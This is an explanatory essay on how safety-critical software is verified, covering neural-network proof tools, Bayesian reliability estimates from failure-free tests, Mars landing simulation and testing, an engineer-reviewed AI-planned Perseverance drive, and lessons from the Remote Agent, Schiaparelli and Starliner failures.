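Many autonomous systems now depend on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. Their inputs, such as camera images, have too many possible values to test one by one, so most leading verification tools use bound propagation instead. The tool starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If that whole range is safe, every input in the starting ranges produces a safe output.

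The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so a tool's failure to prove a network safe does not show that the network is unsafe. Suppose a network subtracts one copy of an input from another, so the true result is always zero. If the input lies between 0 and 1 and the tool treats the copies as unrelated, it will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Tools reduce this error by tracking how values depend on one another and by splitting the inputs into narrower ranges, which takes more computing.

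The networks in an annual competition for these tools give an idea of their reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe more than 20 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
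| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 2 to 6 variables describing the system | The system stays safe from every state the certificate marks as safe |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |
| Two small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same when any pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a proof establishes. Each problem for the largest network concerns small changes to one picture. Proving that one photograph of a stop sign keeps its label under such changes does not show that the network recognises stop signs, and nobody has formally defined a stop sign in terms of pixels. The control tasks come closer to what an engineer wants to know, because the property to be proved covers every state within set limits, but they involve at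 most six variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) also notes that exact methods are hard to scale to systems with many variables and to deeper networks.

Engineers can train networks to make proofs easier, but many inputs remain unproved. One classifier in the competition labelled 85% of its test images correctly. The leading tool could prove that the label would stay correct under tiny changes for only 60% of the test images. For 14%, it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

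The tools have faults too. Eight of the 13 competitors gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example of it. An early version of one tool made 955 such errors. The winner made one and solved 3,164 problems.

A correct proof may also not hold on the computer that runs the network. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations matters. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with such differences, and every tool they tested gave wrong results on them. An ordinary network is unlikely to be this sensitive by accident, but the result means that existing proofs do not strictly cover the network as deployed.

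Proofs can nevertheless cover conditions between those that engineers test. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small networks, of 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car from camera images. At many points along a road, they took a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two in every proportion. They then used bound propagation to calculate the largest average steering error that any combination of these blends could cause. The calculation took minutes, whereas testing every combination of just ten blends at each of the 133 points on one road would take 10^133 simulated drives.

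The proofs agreed with simulated drives in ten of the 12 informative cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network failed the proof, which allowed the fog or darkness to vary from point to point in ways that no drive reproduced. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues used drives on one of the two roads to set the limit on steering error. A car steered by a network trained only in clear conditions also left its lane in full-strength fog, even though the calculated error there was just 69% of the limit. The error exceeded the limit only at a blend of 41%. Ghalan and colleagues treat this as a failure between the test cases, but that does not explain why the car left its lane in full fog, which they did test.

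### Adding failure-free runs to the argument

Evidence from inspection and proof can be combined with test results, because faulty software is less likely than perfect software to pass a long test. By Bayes' rule, after *n* runs without a failure,

P(perfect) = Pperf / (Pperf + (1 − Pperf)(1 − θ)^n)

Suppose an assessor gives the software an even chance of being perfect (Pperf = 0.5) and expects it to fail once in 1,000 runs if it is faulty. Faulty software would then have a chance of 0.999^3000, or about 5%, of passing 3,000 runs. If the software being assessed passes all 3,000, its probability of perfection rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.95.

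If θ could be much smaller, passing the same test would be much weaker evidence that the software has no faults. Software that fails once in a million runs would pass 3,000 runs 99.7% of the time, so passing would barely raise the probability of perfection above 0.5. But faults that rare matter little over the next 3,000 runs, as the table shows.

| Failure rate if faulty (θ) | Probability of perfection after 3,000 clean runs | Chance of another 3,000 clean runs |
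|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| 0.0003 | 0.711 | 0.828 |
| 0.0001 | 0.574 | 0.890 |
| 0.000001 | 0.501 | 0.999 |

The least favourable value of θ for the next 3,000 runs is about 0.0003, which is low enough for faulty software to have a fair chance of passing the test and high enough for it to fail soon afterwards. Zhao and colleagues reworked RAND's mileage example using conservative Bayesian inference, which bases its claims on this worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that when the assessor states only a probability of perfection, the worst case is always a single value of θ, as in the table. So an assessor who starts with a 50% probability of perfection can claim at least an 83% chance of another 3,000 clean runs without knowing θ, and one who starts at 90% can claim 97%. For a period ten times as long as the test, the assessor who starts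 at 50% can claim only 60%, and the figure falls towards 50% for still longer periods.

The worst value of θ depends on the question. For the probability of perfection, the worst case is a θ close to zero, so the guaranteed figure stays at 50% after any number of clean runs. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn against assuming that, if the software is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This seemingly cautious assumption would raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 99.97% after 3,000 clean runs, because faulty software would fail half the time on average and testing would almost certainly have caught it.

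A single relevant failure reduces the probability that the software has no faults to zero. If the assessor has stated no other belief, the guaranteed chance of future success also drops to zero, since the software might fail almost every time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows what further beliefs would help. In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that there are no faults and 99.9% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. After a failure, enough successes can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands to at most 0.905. If the assessor is instead 99.9% sure that the rate is at most one in 1,000, the limit is 0.000045.

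*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that regulators already approve airliners by reasoning of this kind, though without assigning probabilities. Checks on the software support a high probability that it has no faults. A new airliner makes only about a thousand test flights, while the type may make 100 million or more in service, but regulators at first need confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet. The paper offers this account as a hypothesis and proposes asking certifiers what probability of fault-free software they would accept.

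For robotaxis, Zhao and colleagues replace perfection with an engineering goal, such as the hundredfold improvement on human drivers used in their calculation, because a car with perfect software can still kill someone if a tyre bursts. However, if an assessor has stated only a degree of confidence in that goal, no number of safe miles can support a stricter claim.

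## How is a spacecraft tested for a landing it cannot retry?

On 18 February 2021, NASA's rover Perseverance had to land on Mars without help from Earth, because radio signals take minutes to arrive. *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018) gives the planned sequence. The heat shield would be hottest about 85 seconds after the spacecraft entered the atmosphere. A parachute would open at about 230 seconds, and at about 356 seconds the vehicle would release it and continue down on rockets. About half a minute later, the rocket stage would begin lowering the rover to the ground on cables.

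The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that built the rover, could test many parts of this sequence on Earth but never the whole sequence. Its engineers had to gather evidence from partial tests and use simulation to connect the results.

### From requirements to the decision to proceed

*Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) describes how the engineers began with an "event tree" that breaks a successful landing down into all the conditions and events it depends on. Every landing requirement has a place on the tree, but some items on the tree have no matching requirement. For example, a specification might state how fast the camera must deliver an image without mentioning that the heat shield has to be out of the way first.

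Investigations of failed missions show why such gaps matter. From these investigations, White and Tilney (2016) conclude in *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* that checking requirements is necessary but not enough, because some faults appear only when events happen in the mission's order and at its pace, with several activities running at once, on the final version of the hardware and software.

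Programmers then test small pieces of code separately, in unit tests. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, gives figures for a program that helps NASA's crewed Orion capsule navigate. If the capsule loses contact with the ground, the program works out its position from photographs of the Earth and Moon. The program has 8,800 lines of code, and the software that tests it has 35,400. The 2,769 unit tests cover every combination of conditions at each decision in the code, so a decision with three yes-or-no conditions needs eight combinations. Another 18,553 test cases check the program against its requirements, about a tenth of them with abnormal inputs. Inspectors who read the code also found 49 major issues and 305 minor ones.

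Next, engineers test the software in simulators, which vary in how accurately they reproduce the physics of flight and the way the computers and electronics respond to commands. No single simulator was best at both for Perseverance. Those with the most accurate flight physics ran only the landing software. Others ran the complete flight software on workstations, on engineering models (working copies of the flight hardware) and on the spacecraft itself during assembly.

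Perseverance had a new vision system that compared photographs of the ground with a stored map so that the vehicle could steer towards a safe spot. Johnson (2021) explains in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* that simulations covered the full range of operating conditions, while hardware testbeds were used to debug the system and run complete landing profiles. Engineers also tested the system outdoors over real ground and in real light, partly to check the models that the simulations used.

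According to JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021), a helicopter carried an early version of the landing system over varied terrain but could not reproduce a lander's descent. The team therefore flew the system twice in 2014 on Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically. In 2019, a helicopter carried a copy of the final system over Death Valley.

In *fault injection*, testers cause failures on purpose. During a simulated descent, they might cut off a sensor, corrupt a message or restart a computer, then check whether the software recovers. They can also supply unexpected inputs. Prokop and colleagues mention that testers gave pictures with no rocks to a program that picks out rocks for Mars rovers to study.

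The operations team needs testing too. In the last days before a landing, it must work out the spacecraft's course and choose software settings on a tight schedule. The plan for Perseverance included rehearsals to test the team's people, procedures and tools.

Outside reviewers look for what the team has overlooked. *Pre- and Post-entry, Descent and Landing Assessment of the Martian Atmosphere* (Mischna, Villar and colleagues, 2022) reports that scientists and engineers from outside the project reviewed its work on the Martian weather in 2017 and 2018. NASA's Mars programme also requires more than one complete simulation of each landing. JPL used a simulator called DSENDS to check results from the official one, POST2, which another NASA centre maintains. Comparing them can expose a programming mistake in either simulator, but is less likely to expose a mistake about the Martian air, because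 both relied on the same kind of atmospheric tables.

If the evidence for an item on the event tree was incomplete, the plan required the team to do more work or record the remaining risk for a risk review. All essential testing had to finish before launch in 2020, though tests of software and operations continued until the landing. Managers cannot postpone the landing after launch, because a spacecraft on a direct course for Mars will arrive whether or not its team is ready. Later decisions therefore concern only how it should land.

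The InSight lander reached Mars in 2018. At most of the scheduled decision points before landing, its team had to decide whether to fire the thrusters to correct the course and whether to send new settings to the landing software. Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues report in *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Post-Flight Performance Assessment* that the team simulated all four combinations before deciding. About four hours before entry, when it was too late to correct the course, the team ran the simulation again and decided to leave the settings unchanged.

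### "Test as you fly"

Space engineers make ground tests realistic by following the rule "test as you fly". NASA's *Test as You Fly, Fly as You Test, and Demonstrate Margin* (2002), a lesson from the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, defines the rule as making tests and simulations accurately match the planned mission, with some margin added.

Breaking the rule can cause damage in flight even when a repair looks routine. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues describe in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach* how Space Shuttle engineers sometimes plugged damaged oxygen tubes in an engine with small pins. Nineteen pins had come out during ground tests, all but one in the first firing, so a single test firing after each repair would have caught nearly every loose pin. In 1999 Columbia flew with two pins that nobody had tested this way, and one came out and damaged the engine's nozzle.

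Tests of a Mars landing cannot fully meet the rule because engineers cannot reproduce Martian gravity and air on Earth for a whole descent. Some spacecraft in NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, will meet for the first time in space, and Earth's gravity can prevent engineers from connecting them for tests on the ground.

Gill and colleagues propose recording every exception. For each test, engineers would list how it differs from the flight and judge how each difference could endanger the crew or the mission. They would then improve the test if possible and document the remaining risk. The list shows managers the compromises they have to accept, but it can include only the differences that somebody has noticed.

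### Thousands of simulated landings

A *Monte Carlo campaign* is a large set of simulated runs with randomly varied conditions. For a landing, each run starts with random values for conditions such as the spacecraft's speed, its direction and the density of the air. The landing software then flies the simulated spacecraft to the ground, and the simulator responds to its commands as in other in-the-loop tests.

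Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* describes the simulation for Curiosity, a rover that landed in 2012 using a system similar to Perseverance's. The simulation varied 682 inputs and recorded 4,834 outputs per run. A set of 8,001 runs produced a scorecard of about 700 statistics, which engineers compared with the vehicle's limits.

The range of each input matters as much as the number of runs. For Perseverance, scientists used two regional weather models and took the more extreme of the two wind limits at each height. They widened the range of air density by a further 10% in each direction. They also varied both the average wind and the fluctuations around it by up to three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out values are). Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares,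 so the two together covered √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 standard deviations. The simulated lander stayed within its limits even in the most extreme dust storms they tried.

The scientists checked the models' temperatures against observations from six Martian years, but Mischna and colleagues acknowledge that a model can match the temperatures and still get the winds wrong. Both regional models also took the conditions at their outer edges from the same global model, so an error in that model could affect both.

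InSight's scorecard shows what counted as success. These results come from 8,001 runs with normal amounts of dust:

| Measure | Requirement | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | Below 13 times Earth's gravity | 8.15 |
| Force as the parachute opens | Below 15,000 pounds | 14,180 |
| Vertical speed at touchdown | Below 3.4 metres per second | 2.80 |
| Horizontal speed at touchdown | Below 1.4 metres per second | 0.59 |
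| Usable fuel left at touchdown | Above zero | 15.7 kg |
| Overall probability of a safe landing | Above 95% | 99.0% |

The result for each speed and force is the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of runs stayed below. The result for remaining fuel is the amount that 99% of runs exceeded. The design could therefore pass any one of these tests even if about 80 of the 8,001 runs broke its limit.

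The scorecard lists all 8,001 runs as successful but gives the probability of a safe landing as 99.0%. The difference presumably comes from hazards on the ground, which the team had mapped but InSight could not steer around. By the 3/n rule, 8,001 runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 2,700, but only for simulated landings.

### When the model is wrong or incomplete

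The success rate predicted by a simulation can depend heavily on its model, as Curiosity's landing nearly showed. In the last seconds of the descent, the software used only two of its six radar beams because engineers feared that the others would detect the rover hanging below. Two beams could not measure vertical speed directly, so the software inferred it partly from an assumed strength of gravity. That value was too high by about 450 millionths of Earth's gravity, so the rover landed at about 0.65 metres per second instead of the target 0.75. An equal error in the opposite direction would have produced a speed of 0.85, the limit for the rover's wheels and suspension. The simulation had understated this risk because it used a simplified model of Martian gravity, although a more detailed one was available.

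An error in simulated gravity can make the estimated success rate far too high. Suppose simulated touchdown speeds average 0.75 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.03 (a figure chosen for illustration). The limit of 0.85 is then 3.3 standard deviations above the average. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, about one run in 2,300 exceeds the limit, so the simulated success rate is 99.96%. But if real gravity at the site adds 0.1 metres per second, the average rises to 0.85 and half of all real landings exceed the limit. Running the original simulation a million more times would estimate the simulated success rate more precisely but would not reveal this error.

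A simulator may also leave out a danger altogether. Let *s* be the success rate in the simulator, and let *q* be the probability that something it omits will destroy the lander. If the two are independent,

real success rate = (1 − q) · s

If *s* is 99.9% and *q* is 2%, the real success rate is about 97.9%. The simulated runs contain no information about *q*, so engineers have to estimate it from other evidence, such as field tests and earlier missions.

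InSight's simulations had an omission of this kind, though it did no harm. As the lander entered the atmosphere, it rolled slowly in one direction and then the other, which no preflight simulation had shown. It landed about 35 seconds early and more than ten kilometres from the centre of the predicted landing area. When engineers later made the simulated lander roll in the same way, the predicted area moved close to the real landing site. The cause of the roll will probably remain unknown because InSight carried no instruments to measure the air around it. Its predecessor, Phoenix, had rolled in a similar way, which preflight simulations had also missed.

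Engineers allow for errors in a model by setting its known uncertainties larger than they expect. Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* that Perseverance had to land within 60 metres of the spot its software selected. The team predicted an error of 33 metres, and the actual error was 5 metres. Generous margins can cover modest mistakes in many parts of a model at once, but they are less reliable when the model leaves something out, because nobody knows how much margin the omission would need.

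### More than 30,000 ways to fail

Landing simulations mostly vary the conditions around a working spacecraft, but engineers also have to consider what happens when parts of it break. The same is true for a launch, which, like a landing, can go wrong faster than people can react. According to Prokop and colleagues, the fault-management software for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion, has more than 200 algorithms for detecting and responding to failures. They report that engineers considered more than 1,600 failure scenarios and more than 30,000 failure modes, the particular ways parts can fail.

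NASA uses tests for some questions about this software and analysis for others:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the software fly a normal mission correctly? | Tests in a laboratory that brings the rocket's systems together |
| Does each algorithm work as designed? | Trial runs in a logical model and a physics simulation, followed by formal tests in two facilities |
| Is each algorithm needed, and how well does it perform? | Analysis of the failure scenarios, with judgements by engineers, operations staff and astronauts' representatives |

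This division is partly due to the number of possible combinations of failures. If one simulated launch took a minute, a single computer could try 30,000 individual failures in three weeks. Trying every pair would take more than 850 years, even if each failure always happened at the same moment in the flight.

Analysis is also better suited to deciding whether to include an algorithm at all. For example, an algorithm might save a crew on one launch in 10,000 but mistakenly end a healthy mission on one in 2,000. Over 10,000 launches, it would save one crew and lose five missions. NASA will never launch the rocket often enough to measure such rates, so it estimates them for each scenario and compares the lives saved with the missions lost. The comparison is only as good as those estimates, and it leaves out any failure that nobody listed.

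Designers have less to prove if the software is allowed not to act. When NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed in 2004, a program estimated their sideways speed from photographs so that rockets could counteract the wind. The probability of a wrong estimate had to be below 0.1%, but the program was allowed to give no estimate up to 10% of the time. A landing without an estimate might still succeed, whereas a wrong estimate could crash a rover that would otherwise have landed safely. Perseverance's designers followed the same principle, and the rover could still have landed if its vision system had not worked.

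### Checking a route that an AI planned

A bad route can end a rover's travels, though a drive is less final than a landing. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. People on Earth therefore plan most routes as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Perseverance steers itself around obstacles between waypoints.

In December 2025, JPL used generative AI to choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

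Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are readings a rover reports about itself, to confirm the commands were compatible with its flight software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards.

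Rover drivers still adjusted the route through a narrow corridor. Ground-level photographs, which the AI had not received, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. JPL describes the AI as creating the route without input from human planners, but people helped shape the final commands.

Engineers tested and reviewed each plan before using it, so they did not need to know how often the AI makes a bad one. Letting it plan without review would require much more evidence. Two successful drives show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 78%, and they are weak evidence about the AI alone because people had corrected its work.

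### Flights that are allowed to fail

Space engineers also use live testing when a failure will not end the mission. The rock-selection program was useful for science but not essential to the rovers. After ground tests, engineers tried it on Opportunity a few steps at a time, and its success there led to its use on Curiosity.

SpaceX used *shadow mode*, in which new software receives live inputs but cannot act on them, to test software that destroys a rocket if it flies off course. The system ran this way on 13 Falcon 9 flights before taking over in February 2017. It was required to be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence, but at that confidence 13 successes would support only a failure rate below 21%. A normal flight also shows only whether the software would have destroyed a healthy rocket, so evidence that it would destroy a stray one had to come mainly from elsewhere, such as ground tests.

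SpaceX also learned to land its Falcon 9 boosters during missions for paying customers. A booster has done its job for the customer once it separates from the upper stage, and most rocket companies let it fall into the sea. SpaceX could attempt a landing without risking the payload, although the extra fuel and landing legs reduced how much the rocket could carry. In January 2015 a booster ran out of hydraulic fluid for its steering fins and crashed into the landing ship. Another tipped over in April. The first successful landing came that December, and hundreds have followed.

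SpaceX took more risk with Starship, a much larger rocket, because the test flights carried no customer payloads. The first full flight, in April 2023, lasted about four minutes and wrecked part of the launch pad. In June 2024 both stages made controlled splashdowns, and that October the launch tower caught a returning booster. The upper stage broke up on flights in January and March 2025, but completed its main tasks in August and October.

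The main objection is that other people bear some of the risk. Debris from the January 2025 flight fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait. Some of the damage was also foreseeable. In 2023, SpaceX flew before it had finished building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the launch pad. After that flight, American regulators required 63 corrective actions.

Test flights can find faults quickly, but they are weak evidence of reliability when the design keeps changing, as Starship's did. They also have to be frequent enough for engineers to test their fixes. Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, so a team that lost a lander there would normally wait about two years to launch another.

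## What have ground tests missed in flight?

In May 1999 NASA let an artificial intelligence program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Engineers had tested the program for months. About 20 hours after taking control, it stopped carrying out its plan because of a fault that had never appeared in ground tests.

Operators usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an "executive" carried it out command by command. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to detect broken parts and suggest ways to work around them.

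### A pyramid of testbeds

Remote Agent could produce far more sequences of commands than anyone could test, and the most realistic equipment was slow, hard to set up and in demand. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one high-fidelity testbed. They therefore built a pyramid, with many tests on crude simulators and a few on realistic ones. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give the numbers:

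| Testbed | What it included | Processor speed compared with the spacecraft's | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | The team's own simple simulator | 35 times | 269 of the planner, on each of six releases |
| "Babybed" | The flight operating system and the simple simulator | 7 times | Over 300, on each of six releases |
| "Papabed" | A flight processor and the project's official simulators | Equal | 10, once |
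| "Hotbench" | The same, with some spare flight hardware | Equal | 10, on each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | The same, with some spare flight hardware | Equal | 2, on the final release |

That makes about 3,400 test runs, of which 22 were on the two most realistic testbeds. The simple simulators could also skip idle time, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. At the Hotbench's pace, 300 tests would have taken more than two years.

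The team had reason to trust the cheap tests because Remote Agent exchanged messages with the rest of the spacecraft through the same interface on every testbed, with the same range of possible replies. If the program responded correctly on the Babybed to a report of a stuck valve, it should do so in flight. This argument is good for the content of the messages but weaker for their exact timing.

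Nayak and colleagues count more than 800 bugs found and fixed in six months of this testing. Bernard and colleagues list only 580 formal problem reports over two years, probably because developers fixed many bugs without filing a report.

In March 1999 the spacecraft's managers placed new limits on engine and camera use, so the team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had little slack, and the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. Some spacecraft turns also took over an hour, although the tests had assumed 20 minutes at most.

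It was too late to rebuild the whole set of tests, so the engineers concentrated on what would happen if Remote Agent had to make a new plan partway through, which it could do at any of 172,800 seconds. They identified 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a backup procedure.

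### Two threads waiting for each other

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Its first plan was correct, but the planner had searched for it differently than in a ground test the day before. Engineers later found that the spacecraft and the Papabed testbed had different versions of a file listing target asteroids.

Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team saw that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Its executive had stopped, but the spacecraft was healthy. Engineers gathered what information they could and ended the run. By then, the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives.

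The fault involved two threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues published a simplified version of the code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. In it, threads A and B each did some work, signalled the other, and then slept until the other signalled back.

A signal wakes a thread only if that thread is already asleep. The programmers therefore added a counter that goes up by one with each signal. Before sleeping, a thread compares the counter with the value it last recorded. If the counter has gone up, a new signal has arrived and the thread stays awake.

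This precaution leaves a gap between the comparison and the sleep. The deadlock happens as follows, with a counter that starts at 7 for illustration:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Count of B's signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 7 with 7, finds nothing new and is about to sleep | Working | 7 |
| 2 | Paused while B uses the processor | Signals A, which is not yet asleep | 8 |
| 3 | Still paused | Finds no new signal from A and goes to sleep | 8 |
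| 4 | Goes to sleep without comparing again | Asleep | 8 |

A and B now each sleep until the other's next signal, so neither ever wakes. If B had signalled slightly earlier, A would have found 8 on the counter and stayed awake, and if B had signalled slightly later, the signal would have woken A. As with the camera and radio programs, the fix is to make the comparison and the sleep a single step.

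The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. Remote Agent flew it on Friday with the faulty code still in place, because managers did not want to send a barely tested repair. The deadlock did not recur, but a message about the state of the engine never reached Remote Agent, which left its record of the engine wrong. Bernard and colleagues had still not found the cause of this second fault when they reported nine months later. It did no harm, and Remote Agent completed all its objectives. Such faults were tolerable in this experiment because a single command from the ground would have shut the program off.

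### The same mistake, two years earlier

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used model checking, which searches every reachable state of a model of the program, on another part of the executive. They needed about 12 person-weeks to turn roughly 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and one more week to check it. Each search took the computer 20 seconds or less.

Havelund and colleagues found five errors, four of which depended on timing. One had the same structure as the deadlock that later occurred in flight. In that error, a monitoring program compared its counters, decided to sleep, and missed a change that arrived before it slept. Havelund and colleagues also suggested the repair that would have prevented the deadlock.

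The study did not cover the part that failed, because programmers wrote that part after the study ended. The study was also a trial of the method, and its team was not asked to check the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so. At about 250 lines per person-week, a full check would have taken a lot of labor.

After the flight, the same group tried to find the fault over a weekend without learning where it was. On Friday some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model of the suspect code, and on Sunday morning the model checker found the deadlock. But the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is good evidence that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that a routine search of the whole program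 would have found the fault.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had tested Remote Agent's general-purpose code too lightly. Most tests were meant to validate the descriptions of the spacecraft that ran on top of that code, and exercised the code itself only as a side effect. They recommended formally checking the code, since later missions could reuse it and share the cost.

### What 300 hours could show

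Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. By the 3/n rule, 300 failure-free hours support a 95% upper bound of 3/300, or 1% per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 20 hours is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18

The tests were therefore compatible with up to an 18% chance of a deadlock by Tuesday morning. An assessor who began with no idea of the failure rate would have put the chance at about 6% (20/320), using Littlewood and Strigini's formula for surviving a further period. On either figure, the team was unlucky, but not extremely so.

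Like any use of the 3/n rule, these figures assume unchanged software and independent hours. They also assume that an hour on the testbed was as likely to trigger the fault as an hour in flight, which is doubtful. The timing of thread switches depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, and Havelund and colleagues say that nobody had anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

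In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a team member says they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. Those runs would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 per run if they were equivalent to the flight, but most of the formal tests used fast processors and simple simulators, and many exercised only the planner. If the fatal timing could not arise on those machines, more runs there would not have revealed it.

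Longer testing on realistic hardware might have exposed the fault, but slowly. If the fault occurred on average once every 1,000 hours, engineers would have needed about 3,000 hours of testing, or four months around the clock, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Schiaparelli: a parachute that pulled harder than the model

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli, a lander meant to demonstrate a Mars landing before a more ambitious mission. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the official inquiry.

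ESA's project had simulated the entire descent in a Monte Carlo campaign that modeled the air, capsule, parachute, radar and thrusters. A separate test bench ran the flight software on flight-like electronics, but it used simpler physics, and engineers could not feed simulated motion through its rotation sensor to the navigation software. Neither simulation modeled how a parachute lurches sideways and pulses in size when it opens at about twice the speed of sound.

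In flight, the capsule swung under its parachute faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor flagged the reading as out of range, and the flag lasted much longer than the 15 milliseconds the designers expected. Until the flag cleared, the software calculated as if the capsule were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the capsule's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly upside down.

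The radar then worked correctly and measured the distance to the ground along its beam. The software converted this to an altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. The software detected that the radar and its own estimate disagreed. Its designers had assumed that the radar would cause any such disagreement, but also that the lander could not land without it. After five seconds, the software therefore used the radar's distance with the false orientation. The negative altitude met the conditions for releasing the parachute and, three seconds after the thrusters started, for switching them off. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

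The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test, but that test would not have helped because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound. A better simulation would have helped, since a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit when JPL used its own detailed parachute model for the inquiry. The project's own simulations had already produced rotation above 150 degrees per second, but nobody followed up with a worst-case study.

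Engineers could also have caught the problem without knowing anything about parachutes. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved beyond its limit or measured how long the flag lasted. Investigators ran the sensor beyond its limit after the crash, so such a test was feasible. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that computer simulations reproduced the failure when engineers fed in the erroneous data. Simulations of the control system could therefore have exposed the danger earlier if someone had entered an out-of-range reading that lasted long enough.

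### Starliner: tests that stopped too soon

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew on 20 December 2019 without a crew. It was supposed to fire its engines soon after leaving the rocket, to reach a stable orbit. But it had copied the time from the rocket's computer before the rocket set the correct time in the final countdown, so its timer was 11 hours wrong and its software treated the engine firing as already done. Ground controllers commanded the firing by radio, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

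Boeing had tested the software in segments. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland says the company's joint simulation with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated. The engine firing was due about half an hour after liftoff, so a few more minutes of simulation would have exposed the error. A run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team thought it more logical to divide the flight up. But when a test begins after separation, the testers set the clock themselves, so the test can't reveal that the previous segment would have supplied the wrong setting.

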